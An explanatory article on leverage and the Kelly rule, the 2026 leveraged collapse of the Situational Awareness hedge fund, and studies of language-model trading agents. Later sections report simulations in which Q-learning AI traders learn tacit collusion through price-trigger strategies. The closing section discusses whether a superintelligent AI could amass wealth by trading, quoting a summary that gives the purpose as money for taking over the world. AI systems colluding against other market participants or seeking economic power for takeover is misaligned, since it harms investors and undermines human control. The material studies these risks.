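Leverage can turn a profitable investment into a losing one even if no lender interferes. Suppose a share rises by 50% one year and falls by 30% the next. An investor with no debt ends up 5% ahead. An investor who resets leverage to 2 at the start of each year gains 100% and then loses 60%, for a total loss of 20%. At a leverage of 3, the gain is 150% and the loss is 90%, for a total loss of 75%.

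John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much a gambler with an advantage should bet to make money grow fastest in the long run. For an investor, write m for the expected return above the risk-free rate, σ for volatility and L for leverage. If prices move smoothly and the investor keeps leverage constant, money typically grows, on top of the risk-free rate, at a yearly rate of

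Lm − ½L²σ²

The first term is the expected gain, which rises in proportion to leverage. The second is the damage from volatility, which rises with the square of leverage. Growth is therefore fastest when

L = m / σ²

This is the Kelly rule: the best leverage is the expected excess return divided by the variance. Suppose a portfolio of shares has an expected excess return of 20% and a volatility of 40%. The best leverage is 0.2 / 0.16 = 1.25. The table leaves out the risk-free rate:

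| Leverage | Average result after a year | Typical (median) result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +22% | +12.7% |
| 1.25 | +28% | +13.3% |
| 2 | +49% | +8.3% |
| 2.5 | +65% | 0% |
| 3 | +82% | −11.3% |
| 4 | +123% | −38.1% |

The forecast is equally good in every row. The average keeps rising because a few lucky investors make enormous gains, but the typical investor does worse as leverage increases beyond 1.25.

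An investor who overestimates the expected return will borrow too much. One who believed this portfolio would earn 40% above the risk-free rate, when the true figure was 20%, would choose a leverage of 2.5 and typically gain nothing. Even an investor who knows the true figures and uses the full Kelly leverage has a 50% chance of being down by half at some point. With half the Kelly leverage, that chance falls to 12.5%, and the money still grows three-quarters as fast. Choosing the size of a bet is a separate skill from forecasting, and many players in one experiment lost money even after seeing the next day's front page.

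### A fund built on one forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, tried to build a hedge fund on a single large forecast. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI would improve much faster than most people expected. Fortune (2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought the essay made a case that the world had not come close to "pricing in" what was coming. If that was right, share prices did not reflect something anyone could read for free, which should not happen under the semi-strong form of the efficient-market hypothesis.

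He opened a fund of the same name that July, with no experience of managing money. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, his thesis was that more powerful AI would require a massive expansion of chips, memory, data centres and power supply. The fund bought shares in suppliers such as the memory maker SK Hynix and the data-centre company CoreWeave. It shorted software companies such as Adobe and Salesforce because he expected AI to replace their products. It also owned part of Anthropic, then a private company.

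Much of the essay's forecast came true. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the New Yorker's judgement that AI infrastructure spending had come to rival the US defence budget and that software firms were struggling, both as predicted. Varun also lists the fund's returns as 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025, followed by 439% in the first half of 2026. An investor who put in $100 at the end of March 2025 would have had about $1,870 fifteen months later.

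### Three weeks in July

AI shares began to fall sharply in mid-July 2026, as investors worried that companies were spending too much on AI infrastructure for too little return. The Free Press reports that within two weeks most of the fund's favourite shares had fallen by more than 30%, and the software shares it had sold short had risen by a similar amount. The short positions should have protected the fund if all technology shares fell together, but it lost money on them as well as on the shares it owned.

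The fund had borrowed from several large banks, including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America, which held its shares as collateral. As the shares lost value, the banks made margin calls, demands for more cash or securities to support a loan. As in the quant quake, selling to repay loans pushed prices down and forced more selling. *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) explains that this cycle is especially dangerous for a fund with large, concentrated positions.

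Rival traders made things worse for the fund. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, betting that it would have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared what happened to a bank run.

On 24 July, according to Newsday, the fund wrote to investors about its 439% gain and suggested that this was a good time to add money. Five days later it was trying to sell whatever it could. According to 张's *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, the fund negotiated the sale of $3.5 billion of its Anthropic stake to a group of investors but pulled out on the morning of 30 July. Before the market opened that day, the hedge fund firm Citadel bought most of the fund's publicly traded stocks, a portfolio of about $16 billion, at more than 10% below the market price.

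That discount cost the fund at least $1.6 billion. Share prices rallied once investors knew a forced seller had gone, and Sosnick thought Citadel had probably gained a double-digit percentage in less than a day. Shleifer and Vishny's model predicts this kind of transfer, from a trader who has run out of money to one who still has some. Semafor compared the episode to the 2021 collapse of Archegos, another investment firm with a few large bets and a lot of debt. Archegos's failure cost its banks billions, but Aschenbrenner used Citadel's money to repay his lenders, and his investors took the losses.

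### Do the reported figures fit together?

The fund lost 67% in July and told investors that it was still up about 80% for the year, which sounds impossible but is roughly right. The table follows $100 that an investor had in the fund at the start of 2026:

| End of | Reported return for the year | Value of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| May | 270% | $370 |
| June | 439% | $539 |
| July | about 80% | $178 |
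| September | 88.5% | $188.50 |

The July value is $539 × 0.33 = $178, a gain of 78%. The September figure comes from Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, and a 65% loss for the quarter does turn $539 into about $189. These figures imply that the fund gained 46% in June alone and about 6% in August and September together.

Someone who invested at the start of June had lost about half of their money by the end of July, and someone who invested at the start of July had lost two-thirds. A lot of money arrived late. Sosnick writes that the fund grew from $3 billion to as much as $45 billion within months, with up to $20 billion coming from new investments. At the end of July, the fund was worth about $10 billion. If investors had added the full $20 billion to the original $3 billion and withdrawn nothing, they would together have lost about $13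 billion, even though the fund had returned almost 80% for the year.

Reports of the fund's size before the crash vary widely. At CNBC, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) gives a peak of $45 billion in early July, while *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) calls it a $24 billion fund. The Financial Times, cited in Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, says it managed more than $20 billion. Son puts the fund at around $10 billion after the sale, and the Financial Times puts it at more than $10 billion in November. If it had $10 billion left after losing 67%, it started the month with about $30 billion and lost perhaps $20 billion. The widely repeated $35 billion figure is the fall from the $45 billion peak.

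The reported leverage is also uncertain. Son puts it at up to 400%, meaning positions worth four times the fund's own money. Roytburg says the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, which would be a leverage of 4 to 5. Either figure is hard to apply to the whole fund, because at a leverage of 4, a 25% fall wipes out a fund that keeps its positions unchanged, and most of these shares fell by more than 30%.

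Leverage of about 3 fits better, if the fund kept selling as prices fell. If prices fall 30%, a fund that starts with leverage of 3 and sells nothing loses 90%, while one that sells steadily to keep its leverage at 3 loses about 66%, close to the reported 67%. This is only a rough check, because the fund's private stakes probably kept their reported value while its public shares fell, and the sale to Citadel added to the loss. Its leverage on public shares alone may well have been 4.

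### Jane Street's July

Jane Street invested in the fund, and reports disagree about how much of its $15 billion loss in July came from the fund. *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026) attributes all of it to the firm's exposure to the fund. Doherty and colleagues say the fund and losing bets on Asian shares caused part of it.

The second account is more plausible. If a 67% fall in its stake had cost Jane Street $15 billion, the stake would have been worth about $22 billion at the start of July. That is half of the fund even at the highest estimate of its size. "Exposure" may also include Jane Street's own holdings of the same companies, such as CoreWeave, whose prices fell as the fund was selling. Jane Street said its stake was flat for the year. Since the fund was up about 80%, the firm had probably added money during 2026.

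Jane Street could afford a loss that nearly destroyed Situational Awareness because it had other income and plenty of capital. But it still closed many of the positions that had lost money and reduced its risk elsewhere. Turner Batty, the partner who wrote to staff about the loss, said that its "recency" had made the firm more selective. So even a firm with no outside shareholders to frighten may have less money invested just after prices have fallen.

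### After the sale

In August the SEC subpoenaed major banks for information about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) note in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that an inquiry does not mean the fund is the focus of an investigation, and that it may end without action. The fund said it would cooperate.

Aschenbrenner was buying AI shares again by September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian cloud company, at the end of that month. SharonAI fell by 58% in October. Nobody outside the fund knows whether it still owned the shares then, but if it did, it would have lost about $255 million. An unleveraged fund of $10 billion would find that loss, 2.5% of its assets, painful but survivable.

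In November Aschenbrenner was talking to banks and investors about borrowing again and raising new money in 2027. His 24 November letter to investors was more cautious. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that the fund had stopped borrowing and selling short, was not accepting new money and was looking for a chief risk officer. He expected to sell short again one day, and possibly to borrow again, though less than before. He promised investors "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never".

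### Foresight, luck, crowding and financing

Aschenbrenner deserves credit for foresight about AI, because he published his forecasts two years before the crash, when most investors disagreed with them. But an investor who correctly predicts that AI will need more data centres must still judge whether their suppliers' shares are too cheap, which gets harder after the shares have risen several times over. In July, the companies were still building the data centres, but investors had changed their minds about what that was worth.

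Leverage enlarged the fund's returns, so they are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. If the fund kept its leverage at 3 and prices rose smoothly, a gain of about 75% on its positions over six months would have been enough to produce a return of 439%. Much of that 75% could have come from a general rise in AI shares, which anyone could have earned by buying a broad mix of them.

Luck must have helped too. Newsday argues from Kelly's work that mathematics limits how fast money can compound, and that a 439% return was a warning. At the best possible leverage, the typical growth rate above the risk-free rate is half the square of the Sharpe ratio. To grow by 439% in six months without unusual luck, a fund would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.6, almost as high as the 2.72 estimated for Medallion. Medallion reaches that level by making tens of thousands of independent bets a year. Situational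 Awareness had at most a few dozen positions that depended on the same idea, so it probably took more risk than the Kelly rule allows and was lucky for six months. If its portfolio had a volatility of 60%, the Kelly rule would have supported a leverage of 3 only for someone who expected the portfolio to beat the risk-free rate by 108% a year.

The hedge fund manager Cliff Asness, a founder of AQR, told The Free Press that "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly rule limits risk, and investors who follow it borrow less when volatility is high, although The Free Press takes "full Kelly" to mean aiming for the highest possible return regardless of risk. The fund's mistake may have been to go well past full Kelly.

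The effect of crowding is harder to measure. Many investors had copied the fund's holdings from its regulatory filings, which would have pushed prices higher as they rose and left more people wanting to sell when they fell. Short sellers then bet against the same shares. The rally after the sale to Citadel suggests that forced selling, or the fear of it, had pushed prices too low. But AI shares of every kind fell that month, which was the worst for semiconductor shares since 2002, so some of the fall would have happened without the fund.

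Whether the fund could wait depended on how it was financed. If the rough estimate of its leverage is right, the same positions without debt would have gained about 75% in the first half and then lost about 30%, leaving the fund up 23% for the year at the end of July. Investors who had been in the fund since January still did better with the leverage, gaining almost 80%. The leverage hurt late investors most, and it also took away the fund's choice of when to sell.

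One fund's results are not enough to determine how much each of these causes contributed. That would require comparing many funds that made the same forecast but had different amounts of debt, including some too small for rivals to notice. It is also unclear whether waiting would have been profitable. Nebius, a cloud company that had been one of the fund's largest holdings in the spring, fell by more than 35% in July and by another 35% in October, when Situational Awareness was no longer being forced to sell.

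## How well do AI systems trade, and what happens when many traders use them?

The Situational Awareness fund had a good forecast and bet too much on it. Several large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, also bet too much in 2026, when an investment firm let them read the next day's newspaper before trading. In a stricter test that year, small and mid-size models showed no skill at choosing shares. If many AI traders use the same method, in theory they will compete away their profits, but in some simulations they learn to compete less.

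### Trading on tomorrow's newspaper

Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes a trading game that the investment firm ran in November 2023. It gave $50 each to 118 young adults, almost all of them studying finance or business at selective US universities, and let them trade with advance knowledge of the news. Each player saw 15 Wall Street Journal front pages, one from each year from 2008 to 2022. After reading a Wednesday front page, for example, which reported Tuesday's events, a player could trade at Monday's closing prices, and the game closed the trade at Tuesday's.

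Players could bet for or against the S&P 500 and 30-year US government bonds, with positions of up to 50 times their money in each. Elm Wealth blacked out anything that revealed market prices. It chose volatile days, a third of them with employment reports and a third with announcements from the US central bank. Players kept whatever they had at the end, up to $100.

Five very successful traders also played, including the founder of a large hedge fund and a former senior trader at Jane Street. Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (June 2026) gives results for models from four AI companies. Each model read the text of the same front pages and played ten rounds, starting with an imaginary $1 million. It was told to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor with all of their savings at stake.

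| Player | Right about direction | Average stock bet | Average bond bet | Final wealth per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 paid players | 51.5% | 13× | 10× | $1.03 |
| Five expert traders | 63% | varied | varied | $2.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 10.8× | 7.8× | $2.59 |
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 6.9× | 5.6× | $1.47 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 48.8% | 11.9× | 11.3× | $0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3% | 11.7× | 11.2× | $0.49 |
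| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.9% | 5.2× | 3.8× | $3.34 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 62.6% | 6.1× | 5.3× | $2.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 14.6× | 17.6× | $0.53 |

The bets are multiples of the player's money. The last three rows are versions that do more reasoning before they answer.

The paid players did little better than chance. They were right on 56% of their bond trades but only 48% of their stock trades, and they traded stocks more often. About 45% of them lost money and 16% lost everything. A fifth of the players reached the $100 limit, which held down the average payout. All five experts made money, finishing with 1.2 to 5.6 times what they started with.

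### Why did some useful forecasts lose money?

Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 55% of the time but lost almost half its money. Its bets earned an average of 8.3% a day, with daily volatility of 53.3%. Swings that large can turn a positive average return into a loss, as in the earlier examples of too much leverage.

The formula behind the Kelly rule gives Gemini a typical growth rate of 0.083 − ½ × 0.533² = −5.9% a day, which compounds to a loss of about 59% over 15 days. With the same forecasts but bets 70% smaller, Gemini would typically have gained about 20%. Claude Opus 4.7's average daily return was 9.75%, only slightly higher than Gemini's 8.3%, but its volatility was 19.5%, compared with Gemini's 53.3%, and it more than tripled its money.

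Elm Wealth calculates that an investor like the one in the instructions, with forecasts about as good as Claude Sonnet 4.6's, should accept a daily volatility of 7.5% to 15%. The four basic models took on 19% to 39%. All four explained the Kelly rule correctly when Elm Wealth asked them to bet on a coin flip, but they didn't apply it to stocks and bonds.

Elm Wealth then told the more advanced models, along with Grok, to "read" the firm's book about bet sizes before playing. Their bets shrank to between one and four times their money, and all four made a profit. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned $1 million into $1.3 million, though its forecasts were hardly better. Claude Opus 4.7 became so cautious that it finished with $1.4 million, compared with $3.3 million before. Bad bet sizes therefore seem much easier to correct than bad forecasts.

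The paid players had a similar problem. On 8 of the 30 possible trades, about two-thirds of those who traded were right, but they didn't bet more on those trades. Elm Wealth estimates that fixed bets of 6 times their money on stocks and 8 times on bonds would have raised their average gain to 10% without anyone going bust. The experts skipped about a third of the trades and saved their large bets for days when they presumably felt sure.

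The hit rates are weaker evidence of foresight than they look. The models had only 30 market moves to forecast and traded similarly in most rounds, so ten rounds provide far less than ten times the evidence of one. Someone guessing has an 18% chance of getting at least 18 out of 30 right, about Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate, and a 5% chance of getting at least 20, about Opus 4.7's. Front pages also contain some hindsight. For example, a journalist may call a jobs report "weak" because bond prices rose after it came out.

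The models may have remembered some of the days too, since all 15 came before their training data ended. Elm Wealth told them to use only general knowledge and reasoning, and monitored the written reasoning of every model except Grok. But a memory can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning. Perfect recall would have produced hit rates close to 100%, so memory can't have helped very much, but a little help would be enough to raise a hit rate from 55% to 60%.

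### Why backtests of language models mislead

Memory does more harm in backtests, which estimate what a strategy would have earned in the past. A language model has been trained on articles explaining which shares went up in 2021 and why, while an ordinary formula for choosing shares contains information about 2021 only if a researcher fitted it to data from that year.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to buy and sell. All five used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded shares in the Nasdaq-100 index over six months of 2021 and again over the last six months of 2024. The market rose by between 13% and 14% in both periods. In the later period, which GPT-4o's training data could not have covered, the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower than in the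 earlier one, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

Li and colleagues also tested directly what models remembered. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 answered 2,000 questions about markets in 2022 and early 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a particular day. Their average scores ranged from 85% to 93% across question types. In another test, the researchers altered what the agents saw, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing prices with random ones. The agents made the same prediction as before 69% to 82% of the time.

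Memory is the most likely main cause of the drop in returns, because the recall test and the altered inputs both support this explanation. The drop alone would not prove it. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that market conditions also change between an earlier test and a later one.

Many backtests also leave out trading costs. An agent that buys and sells its whole portfolio every day at a cost of 0.1% to 0.2% loses 25% to 50% of its money a year to trading costs. In *The Alpha Illusion*, Ye, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a reproduction of an agent called TradingAgents on five stocks over one year. The reproduction's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. Xu and colleagues warn that no one can recalculate those ratios from the published figures.

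Small changes to a short test can reverse its result. The original test of an agent called FinMem showed a 23% gain on Microsoft shares. With trading costs and a slightly different but equally reasonable test period, the agent lost 22%, according to *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

These faults are common. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers, 75 of which contained a trading test. About half of the tests deducted no costs, and the median test covered 12 months. In 51 papers the test period may have overlapped with the model's training data, and 50 of those papers did not control for it. Zhang used language models to classify the papers, but a script checked that every quotation the models relied on was real.

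Thirteen of the papers reported a Sharpe ratio for their method in the abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2. By Farmer's rule, a year at that ratio would be respectable evidence of skill if the strategy was chosen in advance, but not if it was the best of dozens of prompts and settings tried.

Ye and colleagues concluded that public evidence cannot yet separate real forecasting ability from these errors. According to *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, they also described problems that would remain even with a perfect backtest. One is that traders can't treat a model's stated confidence as a probability. If a model says it is 80% sure of winning an even-money bet but wins only 55% of such bets, a trader who applies the Kelly rule to the stated 80% would stake 60% of their money instead of 10%. Ye and colleagues suggest using language models only to extract information from news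 and company reports, and leaving forecasts, bet sizes and orders to separate programs.

### A stricter test in 2026

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built a backtest in November that avoids many of these faults. Once a week, a model received prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large US companies and decided what to buy and sell. It could own up to ten stocks and could not sell short. Its orders went through at the next day's opening prices, and Wang deducted trading costs, including price impact estimated with the square-root law.

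Many backtests match news to prices by date, so a simulated trade at 4pm can use a headline published later that evening. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and sold them short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026 when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when Wang used the actual publication times and traded at the next opening.

The table shows average returns in three periods. Wang hid company names and dates in these runs to make it harder for the models to use memorized information.

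| | 2020, crash and rebound | 2022, falling market | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | −3.7% | 7.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.9% | −5.3% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.7% | −8.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | 67.4% | −5.9% | 19.0% |

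The models beat the market in 2022 because they kept more than half of their money in cash, but holding cash hurt their returns in 2020. On average they had 69% in shares when the market peaked in February, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, when prices had recovered most of their losses.

Wang separated skill from market returns with a version of Jensen's equation that also allows for the returns of small companies, growth companies and recent winners. None of the 91 runs, including those that showed the models real names and dates, had a statistically significant alpha. A single run is too short to detect an alpha below about 14% a year, but the average alpha over all runs was −2.3% a year (95% confidence interval −4.7% to 0.1%). The models' individual trades did about as well as the same trades would have in a random company from the same industry.

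Neither removing all the headlines nor giving the models headlines about the wrong companies made a measurable difference to returns. The five models that traded regularly all preferred shares with good news, but prices already reflected that news by the time the models could buy.

Remembering how shares had moved does not seem to have helped either. With no data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed share movements over 20-day periods in 2022, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the real one. Yet it earned no significant alpha in 2022, even when it was given company names. A model that can recall the past when asked may not use that knowledge for a different task.

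These results are recent, but they cover a narrow kind of trading. The largest models in the test were mid-size, and the shares were among the most closely watched in the world. The models worked from a summary that Wang's program had prepared, and could not look for information that other investors had missed. A stronger model with time for its own research might do better.

### Live trading, and what professional firms do

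A live test rules out memory because future prices can't be in a model's training data. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes Alpha Arena, a live contest in which the research lab Nof1 gives several leading models real money and lets them trade without human help. Another platform ran 3,505 agents, all using the model Qwen3-235B, that traded cryptocurrency with their users' money for 21 days between February and March 2026.

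Such tests are too short to reveal much about skill. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) write in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that researchers mostly judge live agents by their profits over hours or days. By Farmer's rule, even a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2 would be only about half a standard deviation ahead of random trading after 21 days, so the winner of a contest between several models could easily be the luckiest one.

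Professional firms are a better guide to what AI can earn. Quadrature's $8.7 billion a year shows that machine learning can forecast prices very profitably when specialists build the system, supply the data and control trading costs. But its models forecast share prices, so they are very different from a general-purpose language model that trades after reading a few headlines. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* compares public trading bots with professional quantitative funds and finds the bots badly underspecified. People can spend whole careers on one part of trading, such as estimating its costs, and many of the best techniques are unpublished, so a model can't look them up.

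Funds use language models mostly to help their staff. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury, a finance professor at the University of Texas, says the hedge fund firm Man Group has a system that drafts reasons for trades and spots oddities in unusual data. D.E. Shaw lets trading desks build their own tools under central rules, and Bridgewater requires a portfolio manager to approve any trade that its system suggests. Sury thinks the main benefit is speed. His students use language models to score the tone of hundreds of thousands of company conference calls, which would take people far too long.

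Sury gives no figures for how much money any of this makes. A fund that tests ideas faster will find more real signals, but also more false ones.

### Many AI traders that learn only from prices

A method that works for one trader may stop working when thousands use it. Investors who rely on language models seem especially likely to crowd into the same trades, because so many of them use the same few models. Sury cites research by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, who found that agents built on similar models respond to similar signals in similar ways. In Wang's test, five models from three rival companies bought the shares with the best news.

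*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, July 2026) models how this could affect profits. In the model, human traders each have some private information about what a share is worth, AI traders see only the price, and noise traders buy and sell at random.

Each AI trader learns by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. It tries different rules for how much to buy or sell at each price, keeps score of the profit from each rule, and uses the high-scoring rules more often. The AIs start with different rules and learn at different speeds, but Dou and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions they all end up with the rule that a perfectly rational investor with no private information would use.

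AI traders can profit from prices alone because some human traders ignore what prices reveal. Suppose a share normally worth $100 is really worth $110. The human traders' rough estimates average $110, but because any one estimate may be wrong, each trader gives their own only half weight, and on average they value the share at about $105. Their errors cancel out, so the average estimate deserves much more weight than each trader gives their own. With hardly any noise trading, the price settles near $105, and the AIs learn that when a share rises by $5, it is usually worth $5 more than its new price.

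As more AI traders buy, they push the price towards $110. Working through the model's equations for this simple case gives:

| AI traders per human trader | Price | AI gain per share | Profit per AI trader | Profit of all AI traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | $105.00 | $5.00 | 100 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | $105.45 | $4.55 | 83 | 33 |
| 1 | $107.50 | $2.50 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | $108.75 | $1.25 | 6 | 75 |
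| 9 | $109.50 | $0.50 | 1 | 36 |

The last two columns are scaled so that the highest value in each is 100. Profit per trader falls faster than the gain per share because each AI also buys fewer shares when the gain is smaller. Total profit peaks when there are as many AI traders as human ones. As more AIs join, it falls towards zero along with the profit per trader. The AIs' shared strategy has a capacity, as a single fund's does, but no AI has a reason to stop when they reach it, because each is too small to affect the price and would gain nothing by trading less.

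The AIs do well only in certain conditions, even against humans who ignore prices. Noise trading has to be light enough for the AIs to learn from prices, and the humans' information must be neither too poor nor too good. If it is very poor, the AIs can learn little from the price, and if it is very good, the humans earn more by using it directly. Human traders who understand prices perfectly always earn more than the AIs, because they have private information and can also learn from prices. They also trade less aggressively, to reveal less of their information.

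Dou and colleagues' conclusion that the most sophisticated human traders can always outperform AI depends on their assumption that the AIs have no private signals. They made this assumption to study what an algorithm can learn from trading alone. An AI that read company accounts, analysed satellite images or made its own sales forecasts would have private information. In the model, it would then count as one of the "human" traders, and if it also understood prices perfectly, it would be in the group that always wins. So the result does not limit what an AI that does its own research can earn.

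AI traders that do research could still compete away their profits if they all reached the same conclusions. In Holden and Subrahmanyam's model, this happens almost immediately when traders have identical information.

### When AI traders learn not to compete

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market based on Kyle's model, in which a small number of AI traders all knew something about the value of a share and learned to trade by Q-learning. They could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would and earned more as a result.

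An example shows why restraint is profitable. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $102, and every 500,000 shares of buying raises the price by $1, as in the earlier example of Kyle's model. In this example, the price responds the same way however the traders behave, and noise traders' orders happen to cancel out.

| | Shares bought by each | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
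| Both hold back | 250,000 | $101.00 | $250,000 |
| Both compete | 333,000 | $101.33 | $222,000 |
| One cheats | 375,000 and 250,000 | $101.25 | $281,000 and $188,000 |

A trader who cheats gains about $31,000 that day. If the other trader notices and competes from then on, the cheater loses about $28,000 on every later day with a similar opportunity, so the losses exceed the gain after two such days. An AI trader can't see its rival's orders, but it can see the price, and it can learn to hold back while the price stays near $101 and compete when it goes higher. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

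Noise trading can break this arrangement. If noise traders typically move the price by 10 cents, a price of $101.25 is a clear sign of cheating. But if they move it by $1, as in the original example, the other trader can learn almost nothing from the extra 25 cents. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that price-trigger strategies survived only when there was little noise trading and prices were not very efficient.

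More traders also make restraint harder to sustain. With ten traders in the same example, each earns $50,000 if all of them hold back and about $17,000 if all of them compete, but one that cheats while the others hold back makes about $151,000. The others would have to punish it for four days, instead of two, to make cheating unprofitable.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that AI traders could also hold back because of an error in how they learn, even in noisy markets or when prices were highly efficient. Suppose a large order earns $120 on average, but luck moves the result up or down by $300. A small order earns $100, give or take $50. If the first large order loses $180, the AI trader gives large orders a low score and stops trying them, so it never discovers its mistake. If the first large order makes $420, it tries again and soon learns that the average is only $120. Only bad luck has a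 lasting effect, so the AI traders come to favour small orders.

When every trader makes the same error, they all move the price less and earn more. A program that kept testing large orders, or averaged many more results before rejecting them, would correct the error. It could then trade more than its rivals and take some of their profit. The restraint could therefore easily break down if some firms use better learning methods than others.

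Two assumptions explain most of the difference between the papers. The AIs in *The Limits of AI Trading* have no private information, and each is too small to move the price. The AIs in the simulations have private information and trade enough to move the price, so they can earn more by holding back. A few large AI-run trading firms would be closer to the simulated market, while thousands of small investors using the same chatbot would be closer to the market in *The Limits of AI Trading*, where profits vanish.

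The simulations don't show that real trading firms' programs behave this way. Real markets have many more participants, and a firm that isn't holding back can take the profit that the others leave. Holding back also can't raise the traders' total profit above the $500,000 that one informed trader would make alone in the example. It only lets several informed traders take money that noise traders would have kept under competition, and it leaves the price further from the share's true value.

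## Could an AI gain economic power by trading?

None of the language models in Wang's 2026 test beat the market by a reliable margin, but writers on AI risk have long expected that a much more capable AI would. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in The Independent in 2014 that one can imagine superhuman machines "outsmarting financial markets". The essay *The Awakening Marketplace* suggests that a superintelligence might get rich by trading, and gives the example of Jim Simons, who earned an estimated $2.8 billion in 2007. *Superintelligence 8*, summarising Nick Bostrom's list of AI powers, gives the purpose of getting rich as having "money to spend on taking over the world".

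The usual answer is that trading profits run out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the writers most worried about superintelligence, agree in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that trading on a piece of knowledge corrects the price, so each piece can earn only a limited amount.

They also argue that a market is efficient only relative to a particular trader. Most people can't find a mistake in the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, but the chess program Stockfish can. Similarly, prices that no human can beat might contain errors that are obvious to a superintelligence. It could profit from many pieces of knowledge, but only once from each.

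Some errors may be impossible for anyone to find. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes a researcher, Lawrence, on forecasting too far ahead: "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates." It also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who agreed that experts' intuitions about the future value of individual stocks have almost no validity. Sotala answers that humans may be far from the limit of what can be predicted. In one forecasting contest, the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Quadrature's profits also show that machines can find patterns in share prices where human intuition fails.

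### What could a near-perfect forecaster take?

The square-root law gives a rough upper bound, using these assumptions:

1. An AI trades 1,000 US shares, each with a daily volume of $1 billion. The total of $1 trillion a day is a round figure for the whole US share market.
2. Every share rises or falls by exactly 2% by the next day's close, and the AI is right about the direction 95% of the time. Its edge is therefore 0.95 × 2% − 0.05 × 2% = 1.8%.
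3. Daily volatility is 2%, Y is 1, and trading one share doesn't move the price of another.
4. The impact of buying has faded by the time the AI sells, so selling costs as much as buying. There are no other costs.
5. The AI has all the capital it needs and can sell short as easily as it buys.
6. Nobody else changes how they trade.

The best order is then about $200 million a day in each share, or 20% of its volume, which makes a profit of $1.2 million. Over 1,000 shares and 250 trading days, the AI makes about $304 billion a year. The table shows the result for less accurate forecasters:

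| Right about direction | Edge | Best order, as a share of volume | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.1% | 0.06% | $52 million |
| 55% | 0.2% | 0.25% | $417 million |
| 60% | 0.4% | 1% | $3.3 billion |
| 70% | 0.8% | 4% | $27 billion |
| 80% | 1.2% | 9% | $90 billion |
| 95% | 1.8% | 20% | $304 billion |

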